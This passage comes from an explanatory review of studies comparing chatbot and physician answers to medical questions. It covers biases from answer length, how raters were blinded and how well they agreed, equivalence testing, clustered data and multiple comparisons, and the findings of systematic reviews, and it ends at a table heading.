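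Three health professionals compared each pair of answers without knowing the sources. They preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. They also rated the chatbot's answers higher for quality (4.13 against 3.26 out of 5) and empathy (3.65 against 2.15).

The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words, while the physicians' averaged 52. A quarter of the physicians' replies were 17 words or shorter. These doctors were answering strangers for free, and they may have thought a question needed only a short reply such as "Could be an infected pilonidal cyst", with advice to see a doctor.

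To check how much length mattered, Ayers and colleagues looked separately at the longer physician replies. Evaluators' preference for the chatbot fell to 71.4% among replies above the median length and to 62.0% among the longest quarter. The shortest replies in that quarter were only about 62 words long, less than a third of the chatbot's average. If physicians had written 200 words each, the gap might have shrunk further or disappeared.

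Physicians who write more may also take more trouble, however, so this trend may reflect better replies rather than longer ones. Only an experiment that changes the length and keeps the content the same could separate the two effects.

In one case, all three evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer even though they rated the physician's information higher (4.67 against 4.33). A runner had hit their head on a metal bar and asked whether to see a doctor. The physician gave a short list of warning signs and told the runner to go to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. The chatbot gave a similar list in a longer answer that also explained concussion. The evaluators rated the chatbot's answer far higher on empathy (4.67 against 2.33).

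Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators may have mistaken length for empathy. The chatbot's answers were four times as long as the physicians', so they must have been easy to recognize, even after the researchers removed phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". No patients took part, and the evaluators, who were coauthors of the paper, considered accuracy only as one part of quality.

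Some later studies asked lay readers and often got the same result. Online participants in the empathy study rated chatbot answers as better and more empathic than physicians'. The researchers coded the text for specific features and found that the chatbot more often validated patients' feelings, praised them for seeking help and encouraged them to follow up. It also sounded less hurried.

Other studies come closer to isolating the effect of style. In a survey reported in Healio's *Reassuring findings show that patients are open to AI-drafted messages* (2025), 1,455 people rated replies to messages about a prescription refill, a drug side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Doctors had checked ChatGPT's replies for accuracy, and participants preferred them to the clinicians' own. In *Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026), LLMs rewrote physicians' answers while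 keeping the medical content, and patients consistently preferred the rewritten versions for their clarity and emotional tone.

The Reddit result did not hold in every setting. *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* used questions about inflammatory bowel disease, and evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answers 48.4% of the time. They rated its answers as more complete but almost identical in overall quality (3.98 against 3.95). *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* used questions in Chinese about autism. Evaluators chose the physician's answer in 46.9% of 717 evaluations, ChatGPT's in 34.9%, and the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot's in 18.3%. Whether physicians or chatbots are rated higher may depend a good deal on how much effort the physicians put into their answers.

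### Rheumatologists and their patients

In a study by Carrie Ye and colleagues at the University of Alberta, the chatbot's answers were shorter than the doctors', the reverse of the usual pattern. According to The Medical Republic's *Rheuma patients fail to spot the bot*, the researchers took 30 recent questions from a website where rheumatologists answer the public and put them to Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. They used its "more precise" setting to keep the answers short. The chatbot's answers averaged 69 words and the rheumatologists' averaged 99.

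Seventeen patients each rated ten pairs of answers, and four rheumatologists rated all 30 pairs. The researchers hid the sources of the answers and, according to The Rheumatologist's *Physicians vs. Artificial Intelligence* (2024), did not mention AI when recruiting people or collecting the ratings. Afterwards, they revealed that one answer in each pair came from a chatbot and asked the raters to say which.

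| Measure (scores out of 10) | Patients: AI | Patients: physicians | Rheumatologists: AI | Rheumatologists: physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 7.12 | 7.52 | 5.52 | 8.76 |
| Readability | 7.90 | 7.80 | 7.85 | 8.75 |
| Accuracy | Not rated | Not rated | 6.48 | 9.08 |
| Answers preferred | 45% | 55% | 15% | 85% |

The patients' scores for the AI's and the doctors' answers did not differ significantly on any measure, but the rheumatologists scored their colleagues' answers significantly higher on all of them. The patients identified the AI answer 49% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, while the rheumatologists identified it 97% of the time.

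The rheumatologists could apparently tell the answers apart, as Moore's rater could. They may have suspected a machine from the start, but they scored the answers before anyone mentioned AI, so prejudice against AI is a less likely explanation for the chatbot's lower scores than in a study whose raters know its purpose. Ye and colleagues suggest that brevity lowered the chatbot's comprehensiveness scores, but a 30-word difference in length seems less likely to explain a 2.6-point gap in accuracy.

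Patients' preferences and ratings were unrelated to how accurate the rheumatologists thought an answer was. Patients gave high marks for comprehensiveness to some answers that the rheumatologists marked low for accuracy. To a patient, a fluent answer that covers the expected topics can look complete even when parts of it are wrong.

Specialists in the same field can also favor the model. *ChatGPT4's proficiency in addressing patients' questions on systemic lupus erythematosus* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with five rheumatologists on 95 common questions about lupus, in English and Chinese. Physician's Weekly reports that other rheumatologists rated GPT-4's answers about half a point higher out of ten for satisfaction and empathy. Patients rated the two sides similarly on all six qualities, as they did in Ye's study. The two studies used different GPT-4 chatbots, questions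 and physicians, any of which could explain why the specialists disagreed.

*ChatGPT vs rheumatologists* (Mauro, Raimondi and Ciccia, 2025) compared answers to questions about psoriatic arthritis. ChatGPT's answers were about as accurate as the specialists' and less complete, but patients chose them 49.2% of the time and the specialists' 34.4% of the time. ChatGPT's answers were also easier to read, which may have mattered more to patients than the missing details.

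In urology, too, lay readers favored the chatbots more than experts did. In *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology*, five volunteers without medical training ranked answers from two chatbots and four urologists to 20 questions about an enlarged prostate. On average, they ranked the chatbots' answers well above the urologists' and found them more empathetic. Two experts rated the chatbots' answers as more complete but almost equal in accuracy (4.5 for the chatbots and 4.6 for the urologists).

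Patients and specialists sometimes agree, as in the thyroid study, where both groups scored GPT-4 above the two surgeons. More often they disagree, and neither group consistently rates the model higher than the other does.

Physicians and lay readers still disagreed when rating models from 2025. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate answers from GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from r/AskDocs. The physicians clearly distinguished between the models and scored GPT-5 highest for accuracy and completeness, while the lay readers gave all three similarly favorable ratings. Lay readers tended to find GPT-5's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete.

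The study included no answers written by physicians, so it can't show whether the models outperform doctors. The researchers capped Claude's answers at 300 tokens (roughly 225 English words), which may have lowered its completeness ratings.

### When specialists judge accuracy

Specialists judge accuracy less consistently than one might expect, though they seem the obvious people to ask if lay readers cannot reliably detect errors.

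Jo, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing GPT-4's Performance in Delivering Medical Advice*, collected 251 heart-related questions that medical specialists had answered on the South Korean portal Naver in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They kept only answers of at least 200 characters, which excluded one-line replies like those that lowered the physicians' scores on Reddit. GPT-4's answers were still longer, averaging 190 words against the specialists' 139.

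Three cardiologists, blinded to the source, judged which answer to each question was more accurate. The majority favored the human expert on 132 questions (52.6%) and GPT-4 on 119 (47.4%), a difference that was not significant. The abstract reverses these figures, but the vote counts in the results section confirm that the majority favored the human expert on 132.

The cardiologists rated 21.1% of the experts' answers as highly accurate, compared with 12.6% of GPT-4's, but they also rated more of the experts' answers as poor (4.6% against 0.4%). A hospital worried mainly about dangerous advice might reasonably prefer GPT-4's more uniform answers, while a patient with an unusual problem might do better with the experts. The experts won more often on questions about drugs and possible diagnoses, and GPT-4 won more often on questions about whether to go to the hospital, though these differences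 could be due to chance.

All three cardiologists agreed on the more accurate answer for only 95 of the 251 questions (38%), compared with the 25% expected by chance. They were not necessarily careless, because many of the pairs were probably close in quality. But with agreement this low, a different panel could have reversed a result as narrow as 132 to 119.

The expert's answers averaged 162 words when the cardiologists judged them more accurate than GPT-4's, and 114 words when they favored GPT-4's. As on Reddit, the longer answers may have been better informed, or the extra detail may have made them seem so.

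Specialists can agree about which answer is better and still disagree about which statements are wrong. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert each judged 70 pairs of answers to real-world questions about medicines. All three preferred the physician's answer to ChatGPT's in at least 97% of cases. They also looked for factual errors:

| Evaluator | ChatGPT answers with errors | Physicians' answers with errors |
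|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Advanced | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| Expert | 55.7% | 17.1% |

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.94 for preference but only 0.49 for errors, which they considered insufficient. All three evaluators found far more errors in ChatGPT's answers, so their disagreement does not affect the ranking. But the error rate depended on the evaluator, since the advanced evaluator found errors in a third of ChatGPT's answers and the expert found them in more than half.

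This is a good reason to be cautious about a 4.3 for accuracy from five neurologists who had no reference answers, or a 4.6 from a single neuropsychologist. The raters may have missed errors on both sides, and errors are probably easier to miss in smooth, well-organized prose. None of these studies tests this directly, although the behavior of the patients in Ye's study is consistent with it.

### More complete, slightly more accurate

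*Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy and completeness on separate scales, and the AI's lead was about twice as large on completeness. The researchers tested Healink, a system they had built to answer patients' messages after a medical visit. Healink gives an LLM access to the patient's prescriptions and earlier records as well as medical guidelines, so it has far more information than the chatbots in the dementia studies.

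Sixteen physicians rated answers to 85 real messages from patients in China without knowing who or what had written the answers. They scored accuracy and completeness from 0 to 3. The original replies from physicians averaged 2.28 for accuracy and 2.05 for completeness. Guan and colleagues report that Healink, an LLM-based system, scored 7.5% higher on accuracy and 16.1% higher on completeness. Averaging the scores they list for four versions of Healink, each running on a different LLM, gives smaller leads of about 6% and 15%.

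The physicians who wrote the original replies were handling 40 to 60 such messages per shift, and the researchers attribute most of the completeness gap to this workload. The researchers present the replies as examples of ordinary practice, not as the best a physician could write. As with the consent forms and the spoken answers in Tehran, the comparison is therefore a poor test of what physicians know.

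The scales favored long answers. To score 3 for completeness, an answer had to offer guidance "beyond standard expectations", so a short reply that fully dealt with the patient's question could not get the top score. Omissions could also lower the accuracy score, because the description of a 1 includes "minor factual inaccuracies or omissions". Some of the lead in accuracy may therefore be due to more complete answers.

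Guan and colleagues describe agreement between raters as substantial because about 75% of cases were within one point of the reference scores. If that figure refers to the separate 0-to-3 scores, this is a weak test, because two people choosing scores at random would be within one point of each other 62.5% of the time.

### How to design better ratings

Raters should judge accuracy against a standard rather than their own impressions. Before anyone sees the answers, specialists could list what a correct answer must include and which statements would be wrong or dangerous. At least two of them would then check each answer against the list independently and settle disagreements with a third, as the surgeons did in the first bariatric study. Researchers should report the number of harmful errors separately, because high scores for tone and coverage can hide a harmful error in the average. They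 should also choose the main measure in advance, so that accuracy isn't just one of eight rated items.

Length is harder to handle, because a longer answer can be better if it is more thorough. A patient may be better off with 211 words from a chatbot than with 52 from a doctor. Researchers could compare the physicians and the model twice, once with the same word limit and once with no limit. If the model leads only when there is no limit, its advantage is mostly that it writes more. Moore and colleagues tried setting the same word limit, but five questions and one rater were too few to settle much.

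Editing the answers into a common style, as *Cancer-Myth* did, would help with blinding. But it would also remove some of what patients like about the model's answers, so it suits a test of medical knowledge better than a test of communication.

Ye's blinding procedure is worth copying. Researchers should compare raters' guesses about the source of each answer with chance, which is 50% for pairs and 25% for sets of four. If raters guess better than chance, researchers can check whether the model still leads among the answers that raters attributed to the wrong source. That check will require many more questions than the five Moore used.

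The raters should include enough of the people who will use the answers to show how their ratings differ. For dementia, that means both older spouses and students who help care for a parent or grandparent. No rater should be an author of the study. The analysis must also account for the fact that 100 ratings from five people are not 100 independent opinions.

Finally, researchers could test whether relatives understand the answers, which would be more useful than asking whether they are satisfied. After reading an answer about medication, a relative could say what they would do if the patient missed a dose, or which side effects would make them call a doctor, and specialists could mark those replies as right or wrong. The satisfaction score of 3.7 for both sides doesn't measure understanding.

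## The statistics: how one result can be called better or no different

After choosing the questions, physicians and raters, researchers still have to decide what a gap between two scores means. One paper may report a gap as the model doing better, while another reports a similar gap as no difference.

Majchrowicz, Boczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology Examination*, tested ChatGPT on Poland's national specialist examination in cardiology from spring 2025. The 153 doctors who sat it had all completed their cardiology training, and they averaged 72.5% on its 120 multiple-choice questions. In August 2025, the researchers entered the same questions in Polish. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, got 79.2% right and GPT-4 got 77.5%. (The paper's table of answers labels the older model GPT-4o. That is probably correct, because OpenAI had already removed GPT-4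 from ChatGPT.)

Neither model's lead over the cardiologists was statistically significant (p = 0.10 for GPT-5 and 0.22 for GPT-4). One headline could read that GPT-5 beat cardiologists by almost seven points, and another that AI and cardiologists did equally well, but the data don't establish either claim.

### How precise an examination score is

An examination is a sample of the questions its writers could have asked. On another 120 questions, GPT-5 would probably have scored somewhat higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval shows how large that variation could be. For a percentage score, the usual formula is:

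p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers (not the p value) and n is the number of questions. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the score on one set of questions and the average score over many such sets.

For GPT-5, the formula gives 0.792 ± 1.96 × √(0.792 × 0.208/120), or 0.792 ± 0.073. The interval runs from about 72% to 86%, so the physicians' average of 72.5% lies just inside it. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many questions, because n is under the square root.

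An examination of this length can reliably detect only large gaps. The model would have to be about 11 points better than the average physician for the study to have an 80% chance of a significant result. If GPT-5 were truly five points better, a study like this would find no significant difference more than three times out of four.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how many questions are needed to compare two models. Under plausible assumptions about how much their scores vary, detecting a three-point gap 80% of the time takes about 970 questions. Few of the medical studies use nearly that many.

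### Why "not significantly different" does not mean "equal"

A small study can easily miss a real difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a paper on testing shrunken versions of LLMs, points out that with few enough questions, no difference is detectable at all. Yet researchers often treat a non-significant result as proof of no difference. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 articles and estimated that 76% to 85% of those discussing a non-significant finding made this mistake.

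Medical AI papers make this mistake too. In *Bridging the experience gap* (Yang, Zhang and Wang, 2026), junior anesthesiologists who consulted an LLM scored four points lower than senior colleagues on a 100-point safety scale. The difference was not significant, and the paper calls the groups' safety "comparable". But the confidence interval ran from the juniors scoring 6.8 points higher to 14.8 points lower, and a 14.8-point gap could be serious.

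An equivalence test starts with a margin, the largest difference that researchers would consider too small to matter. The two one-sided tests procedure then determines whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. Researchers can do this by calculating a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checking that all of it lies inside the margin. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) is a widely used guide to the method, which drug regulators have long applied to generic medicines.

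The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests, one at each end, allows a 5% chance of error. Its margin is therefore 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. GPT-5 leads the physicians by 6.7 points, with a 90% interval of 6.7 ± 6.1, or 0.6 to 12.8 points.

Majchrowicz and colleagues did not set a margin. The table shows what their results would support with a margin of five points and with a much looser one of 15.

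| Claim | What the interval for the lead must do | GPT-4 (lead of 5.0 points) | GPT-5 (lead of 6.7 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the physicians | 95% interval entirely above 0 | No (−2.5 to 12.5) | No (−0.6 to 14.0) |
| Equivalent within 5 points | 90% interval entirely between −5 and 5 | No (−1.3 to 11.3) | No (0.6 to 12.8) |
| Not worse by more than 5 points | Lower end of 90% interval above −5 | Yes | Yes |
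| Equivalent within 15 points | 90% interval entirely between −15 and 15 | Yes | Yes |

The study supports the claim that GPT-5 was non-inferior to the physicians, meaning that it was not worse by more than the five-point margin. It does not show that GPT-5 was better than the physicians or equivalent to them. The paper warns against interpreting the lack of significance as equivalence.

The last row shows why researchers should fix the margin before they see the data. Anyone who wanted to report equivalence could otherwise pick a 15-point margin afterwards, even though a gap that large could separate a strong candidate from one who barely passes. Researchers may be similarly tempted to claim superiority. GPT-5's 90% interval starts just above zero, so a team that had planned to test only for a lead by the model could have reported that GPT-5 was better.

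Even if a model had tied with the physicians at 72.5%, the result would not have shown equivalence within five points, because the 90% interval for the difference would have extended 6.7 points either side of zero. The examination would need at least about 216 questions for a tie to show equivalence, and roughly 680 for an 80% chance of showing it when the model really is as good as the physicians.

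### Choosing the margin

There is no universal margin. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, suggest asking how large a result would have to be to change clinical practice. For an examination, the margin could reflect how much scores differ among doctors whom hospitals already treat as interchangeable. For answers about drug doses, even a small increase in dangerous errors might be too much.

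Rating scales need a margin as well. *Evaluating LingualAI*, a comparison of AI translation with certified human interpreters, set a margin of 0.30 points on a five-point scale before the analysis. The researchers based it on the typical spread of such ratings, earlier studies and the views of bilingual clinicians, who thought a difference of that size would begin to affect their confidence in a translation. Readers who would prefer 0.2 or 0.4 can see the reasoning and disagree with it.

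A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. With thousands of ratings, a gap of 0.05 points could have a p value below 0.001 and still lie well inside a margin of 0.30. Tomek and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the size of the difference and its uncertainty regardless of the test result.

### Two models, two questions apart

GPT-5 answered 95 of the 120 cardiology questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 93. A paired test, the kind the arthroplasty study needed, uses only the questions that only one model got right. Both models were right on 88 questions and wrong on 20. Of the other 12, GPT-5 got seven right and GPT-4 got five. Twelve coin tosses would usually split at least that unevenly, and the p value is 0.77.

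Majchrowicz and colleagues tentatively suggest that GPT-4 was stronger on theory, where it led by three questions out of 62, and GPT-5 on clinical cases, where it led by five out of 58. The paper describes a paired test for comparing the models, but its p values for these gaps (0.47 and 0.29) come from a test that treats the two sets of answers as separate samples. An exact paired test gives 0.25 and 0.18, which is still weak evidence that the models have different strengths.

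The paper lists the percentage of physician candidates who got each question right, which also allows a paired comparison with GPT-5, question by question. The calculations in the table treated the physicians' 72.5% average as fixed, but it too would have changed on a different set of questions. The paired comparison accounts for this. It gives a 95% interval from −0.2 to 13.4 points, slightly narrower than before, and a 90% interval from 0.9 to 12.4, and neither changes the verdicts.

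Miller recommends paired comparisons whenever two sides answer the same questions, because they usually give a more precise result without extra data. The gain here was small because many questions were hard for only one side, although the candidates did score lower on the 25 questions GPT-5 got wrong (59%) than on the rest of the exam (76%).

### Answers that are not independent

These formulas assume that each answer is independent evidence, which is often untrue when one physician writes several answers. A neurologist who writes short answers full of jargon will probably do so for most of the 14 questions, so their tenth answer adds less information about neurologists in general than the first answer from a different neurologist.

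Statisticians call such groups of related observations clusters. They measure how alike the observations in a cluster are with the intraclass correlation, ρ. At ρ = 0, two answers from one physician are no more alike than two answers from different physicians. At ρ = 1, a physician's answers all get the same score, and one answer is as informative as 14. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, the design effect:

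Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per physician. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent answers that would carry the same information.

In *Assessing the Role of the Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) in Alzheimer's Disease*, four neurologists each answered 14 questions, giving 56 answers. The paper does not report ρ for these answers. If ρ were 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 13 × 0.2 = 3.6, and the 56 answers would carry about as much information as 16 answers (56/3.6) from 16 different neurologists. A correct confidence interval for their average would then be almost twice as wide as one that ignores clustering.

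Asking the same four neurologists more questions would help very little. At ρ = 0.2, each physician can contribute at most the equivalent of five independent answers (1/ρ), so four can contribute at most 20. Fourteen neurologists answering four questions each would also produce 56 answers, but with a design effect of 1.6 and an effective sample size of 35.

The true value of ρ could well be higher than 0.2. Yang and colleagues measured it for 48 anesthesiologists who each worked through 20 written cases, and found values from 0.40 to 0.44. At 0.4, the neurologists' 56 answers would carry about as much information as nine independent answers, and the anesthesiologists' 960 scored answers about as much as 110.

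Ignoring clustering makes confidence intervals too narrow and p values too small, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains for patients who share a clinic. It can also create false evidence of equivalence. The relatives in the Alzheimer's study gave the models and the neurologists the same average score, 3.9. If the paper's standard deviations (0.6 and 0.8) describe the spread between answers, and all 56 answers on each side count as independent, the 90% interval for the difference extends 0.22 points either side of zero, inside the 0.30 margin from the translation study. If the neurologists' answers count as only 16 independent answers, the interval extends 0.36 points either side, beyond the margin, and no longer supports equivalence.

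Ratings are clustered too. Five raters who score the same answer are all reacting to the same text, and asking one rater to score three statements about satisfaction is nearly the same as asking one question three times. In the Alzheimer's study, the two extra satisfaction statements added little information about whether the answers were better, but they probably made the p value much smaller.

Questions can also form clusters, for example when an examination asks several about one patient. Miller found that on a reading test that asked several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times as large as the one calculated without accounting for the groups.

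Whether a difference is significant can depend on what the test counts as one observation. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, GPT-4 scored 0.58 points higher than the surgeons, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.216). If every answer counted as independent, the published averages and standard deviations would put that difference at more than six standard errors. The paper does not explain what its test counted as one observation.

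### Pooling unlike groups

That study's main comparison pooled seven chatbots into one group and three kinds of clinician into another, called "experts", so the gap depends on the makeup of each group. If the researchers had recruited nine surgeons and four fellows instead of the reverse, and each kind of clinician had kept its average, the experts would have scored about 2.14 instead of 1.92. Leaving out the two ChatGPT models would have lowered the chatbots' average from 2.55 to 2.40, only 0.04 above the surgeons' 2.36. GPT-4, by contrast, scored 1.19 points more than the fellows. The pooled comparison's p value, below 0.001, applies only to this mixture of chatbots and clinicians.

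The Alzheimer's study pooled the models' answers across GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and across English and Chinese. This doubled or quadrupled the number of model answers per question without adding questions. Pooling is reasonable when the groups are interchangeable, but a non-significant difference between them does not show that they are.

### Many comparisons

When a model and medical experts perform equally well, a test comparing them at the usual significance threshold has a 5% chance of a false positive. With three independent tests of this kind, the chance of at least one false positive is 14%. With 45, it is about 90%.

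The sleeve gastrectomy study compared every chatbot and every type of clinician with every other, a total of 45 pairs among ten groups, and repeated the comparisons for each of five topics. The researchers used Tukey's method, which sets a stricter threshold for significance to account for all the pairs in one set of comparisons, but not for the other sets. Many of the 45 pairs, such as Bing against Claude, do not bear on whether chatbots can advise patients, and including them made it harder to detect a difference between GPT-4 and the surgeons.

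The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Majchrowicz and colleagues divided it by three, to get 0.0167. GPT-4 scored 85.5% on the theory questions and the physicians scored 74.3% (p = 0.044). Without the correction, the paper could have reported that GPT-4 outperformed cardiologists on theory. The paper reports eight such p values, so dividing by eight would have set a stricter threshold of about 0.006.

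Correcting for multiple comparisons makes false positives rarer but real differences easier to miss. A result that loses its significance after correction is therefore even weaker evidence that models and experts perform equally well than a result that was never significant.

Many researchers don't correct for multiple tests. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a review of radiology research, found that a third of the studies had three or more human readers. Only 18.3% corrected their p values, and 13.4% used methods designed for several groups or repeated measurements.

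### Averaging ratings

A Likert scale puts ratings in order, but the steps between them are not necessarily equal. Averaging the ratings counts each step as one point, even though the difference between "disagree" and "neutral" about an answer's accuracy may matter more to a patient than the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree".

The number of points assigned to each rating can change which side wins. Suppose one set of answers gets ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 4, and another gets 5, 5, 3 and 2. The first set wins by an average of 4.0 to 3.75. But if raters think a top answer is much better than a good one, and the top rating is worth 7 points instead of 5, the second set wins by 4.75 to 4.0. Readers can't tell from the ratings alone which scoring is right.

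An average can also hide a very poor answer. Four ratings of 4 have the same average as three 5s and a 1, but the answer rated 1 may harm a patient.

The Mann-Whitney test in the Alzheimer's study uses only the order of the ratings, so unequal steps between them don't affect it. But the paper describes the size of the gap with its headline averages (4.4 against 3.9), which measure something slightly different from the p values. Reporting the share of answers at each rating would be clearer.

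*Evaluating the appropriateness and safety of generative AI in delivering lifestyle guidance* compared three LLMs with a heart-rhythm specialist and split the ratings into two categories. For empathy, the top two ratings on a five-point scale counted as high and the other three as low. This makes the result easy to interpret as the odds that an answer is highly empathetic. But the split discards information, and researchers could choose the dividing point to get the result they want. Ordinal regression is usually a better choice because it uses all the categories without assuming that the steps between them are equal.

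### A sounder analysis

Researchers should fix their main outcome, one physician group and one margin before collecting any answers. They should also decide whether they want to show that the model is better, equivalent or not worse, since each claim needs a different number of questions and physicians.

For rated answers, they can then fit a mixed-effects model, a statistical model that estimates several sources of variation at once. In its simplest form:

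score = average + source + question + physician + rater + leftover variation

The "source" term is the difference between the LLM and the physicians, the quantity the study is meant to measure. The question, physician and rater terms allow for some questions being harder, some physicians writing better answers and some raters being stricter. Another term for each answer accounts for several raters scoring the same text. The researchers can then compare the 90% interval for the source term with their margin.

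Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, came close to this. They compared consent information written for each of 70 rheumatology patients by a physician and by a DeepSeek model. Three rheumatologists rated all 140 texts without knowing the source. The researchers named a single main outcome, a total quality score, and their statistical model included terms for the patient's case, the text and the rater. The LLM's texts scored about ten points higher (95% interval 9.4 to 10.5).

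Their statistical model did not account for which physician wrote each text, however. If a few doctors wrote most of the 70 forms, the uncertainty is larger than that narrow interval suggests. The total score also did not reflect a serious weakness in the LLM's texts. About 27% of them contained information that the patient's records did not support, while none of the physicians' texts did. The count of harmful errors therefore needs a separate margin.

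No statistical model can make up for having too few physicians. In the lifestyle study, only one specialist answered the questions, so the data can't separate the difference between LLMs and specialists from that one doctor's habits. Four neurologists are also too few to reliably estimate how much neurologists vary. Recruiting 20 or 30 physicians and giving each a few questions would usually be more informative than giving a handful a long questionnaire. It might also be easier to organize, since each physician would have less to write.

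Researchers should also ask the model each question several times, because its answers vary. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest gap that a comparison of two models on 198 questions could reliably detect was 13.2 points if each model answered once and 7.5 points if each answered ten times. The analysis must treat repeated answers to the same question as a cluster, not as new questions. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, since this changes the model's behavior and can increase the variation between questions.

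Many teams cannot recruit enough physicians to reach a firm conclusion, but their results can still be useful if they report them accurately. *The Quality of AI-Generated CABG Counseling*, which compared two LLMs' answers about heart bypass surgery, acknowledges that it averaged its raters' scores, had no main outcome and did not model the variation between questions and raters. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which tested LLMs and five physicians on 90 questions, describes its human scores as a reference for how hard the questions were and does not claim that the study could show either side to be better or the two to be equivalent.

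## What the systematic reviews conclude

In a systematic review, researchers search databases for every study that meets criteria they set in advance, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which studies a reader happens to find. Several teams have reviewed studies comparing LLMs with clinicians this way. The models did better in most studies of answers to patients' questions, while clinicians did better in most studies of diagnosis.

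### Answers to patients' questions

*Large language models versus healthcare professionals in providing medical information* (Jacobs, Oosterhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies that compared LLMs' answers to patients' questions with professionals' answers or with clinical guidelines. The studies came from a search of two medical databases up to June 11, 2025. Twelve favored the LLM, six had mixed results and two favored the professionals.

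The 20 studies used between eight and 251 questions and between one and 42 raters. All tested ChatGPT, and some also tested other chatbots. Ten took their questions from lists of frequently asked questions, six had physicians write them, one combined these methods, and only three used questions that patients had sent to an online health service. The reviewed evidence is therefore mostly about general questions, the kind on which the models also did best in bariatric surgery.

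The 12 studies that "favored the LLM" also did not necessarily find that it outperformed doctors. In their discussion, Jacobs and colleagues describe these studies as finding ChatGPT to be a viable alternative, which it could be without giving better answers than a doctor. Where the comparison was with a guideline, the model was not compared with doctors at all.

The count is slightly uncertain. Jacobs and colleagues include a throat cancer study among those with mixed results, although it is not one of the 20, and they don't classify a study of Dravet syndrome, a rare form of epilepsy. They also report that six of the nine studies with the lowest risk of bias favored the LLM. That figure is correct only if the Dravet study is one of the six, which would make the overall count 13, five and two.

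### What counting verdicts can show

Adding up verdicts like this is called vote counting, and it can show whether results lean one way. If each of the 14 clear verdicts had been a coin toss, 12 or more would have favored the models only about 0.6% of the time. The lean toward the models is therefore probably not due to chance, although "viable alternative" is a lower bar than outperforming experts in a fair comparison.

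Vote counting does not show how large the difference is, and it gives every study the same weight. The thyroid study, in which GPT-4 outscored two surgeons on every measure, counts as much as the Korean cardiology study, which had nine times as many questions and found a near tie.

Counting how many studies found a significant difference can also mislead when the studies are small. Suppose models really were slightly better, and each study had a 30% chance of detecting the difference. About 14 of 20 studies would then find no significant difference, and a reader would wrongly conclude that models and professionals were equally good. Adding more studies of the same size would make that conclusion look better supported.

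A flaw that many studies share also does not cancel out. If raters reward long answers, and chatbots write longer answers than busy doctors in most of the studies, most of the studies will favor the chatbot for that reason. Jacobs and colleagues argue that measurement methods had little influence, because all the studies compared LLMs with professionals or guidelines. But studies with a similar aim could still have measured performance in ways that favored one side.

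The verdicts also provide little evidence about which topics suit a model. The two against the LLMs were on dermatology and laboratory results, but Jacobs and colleagues cite other research in which LLMs did better than people on both.

### A reassuring risk-of-bias rating

Reviewers usually rate each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design pushed the result in one direction. Jacobs and colleagues rated none of the 20 studies as high risk. One author did the ratings, using ROBINS-I, a tool for studies that compare treatments without assigning patients to them at random.

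Much of ROBINS-I deals with problems that arise with patients. People who choose a treatment may be healthier than those who don't, and some drop out before the study ends. These problems don't arise with questions typed into a chatbot, so every study scored well on confounding and missing data. The tool was not designed to detect the main problems in chatbot studies, such as physicians who answered in a hurry, test questions in the model's training data, or raters who recognized the chatbot's style.

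Studies without blinded raters, or with only one rater, could get an intermediate rating for how they measured outcomes, but reviewers did not consistently mark them down even that far. Jacobs and colleagues list a urology study with one rater among the nine studies with the lowest risk of bias.

They suggest that the less biased studies favored LLMs more often. But their own figures require counting the Dravet study as a win for the model, and LLMs then come out ahead in six of the nine least biased studies and seven of the other 11, which is practically the same share.

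*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* describes the weaknesses of its ten studies in words instead of using ROBINS-I, a risk-of-bias tool, because the study designs varied so much. It pools ratings of only one quality, empathy, from four studies. The LLMs scored about one standard deviation higher than physicians (1.02, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 1.60). If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average LLM answer would be rated more empathetic than roughly 85% of physicians' answers.

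### Diagnosis

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) covers a different task, in which a model reads a case and names the disease. It averages the results of 83 studies published between June 2018 and June 2024, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The models were right 52.1% of the time (95% interval 47.0% to 57.1%).

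Only 17 of the studies also tested physicians. Takita and colleagues classed trainees and residents as non-experts and everyone more senior as experts.

| Physicians | Lead over the models (percentage points) | 95% interval | p value |
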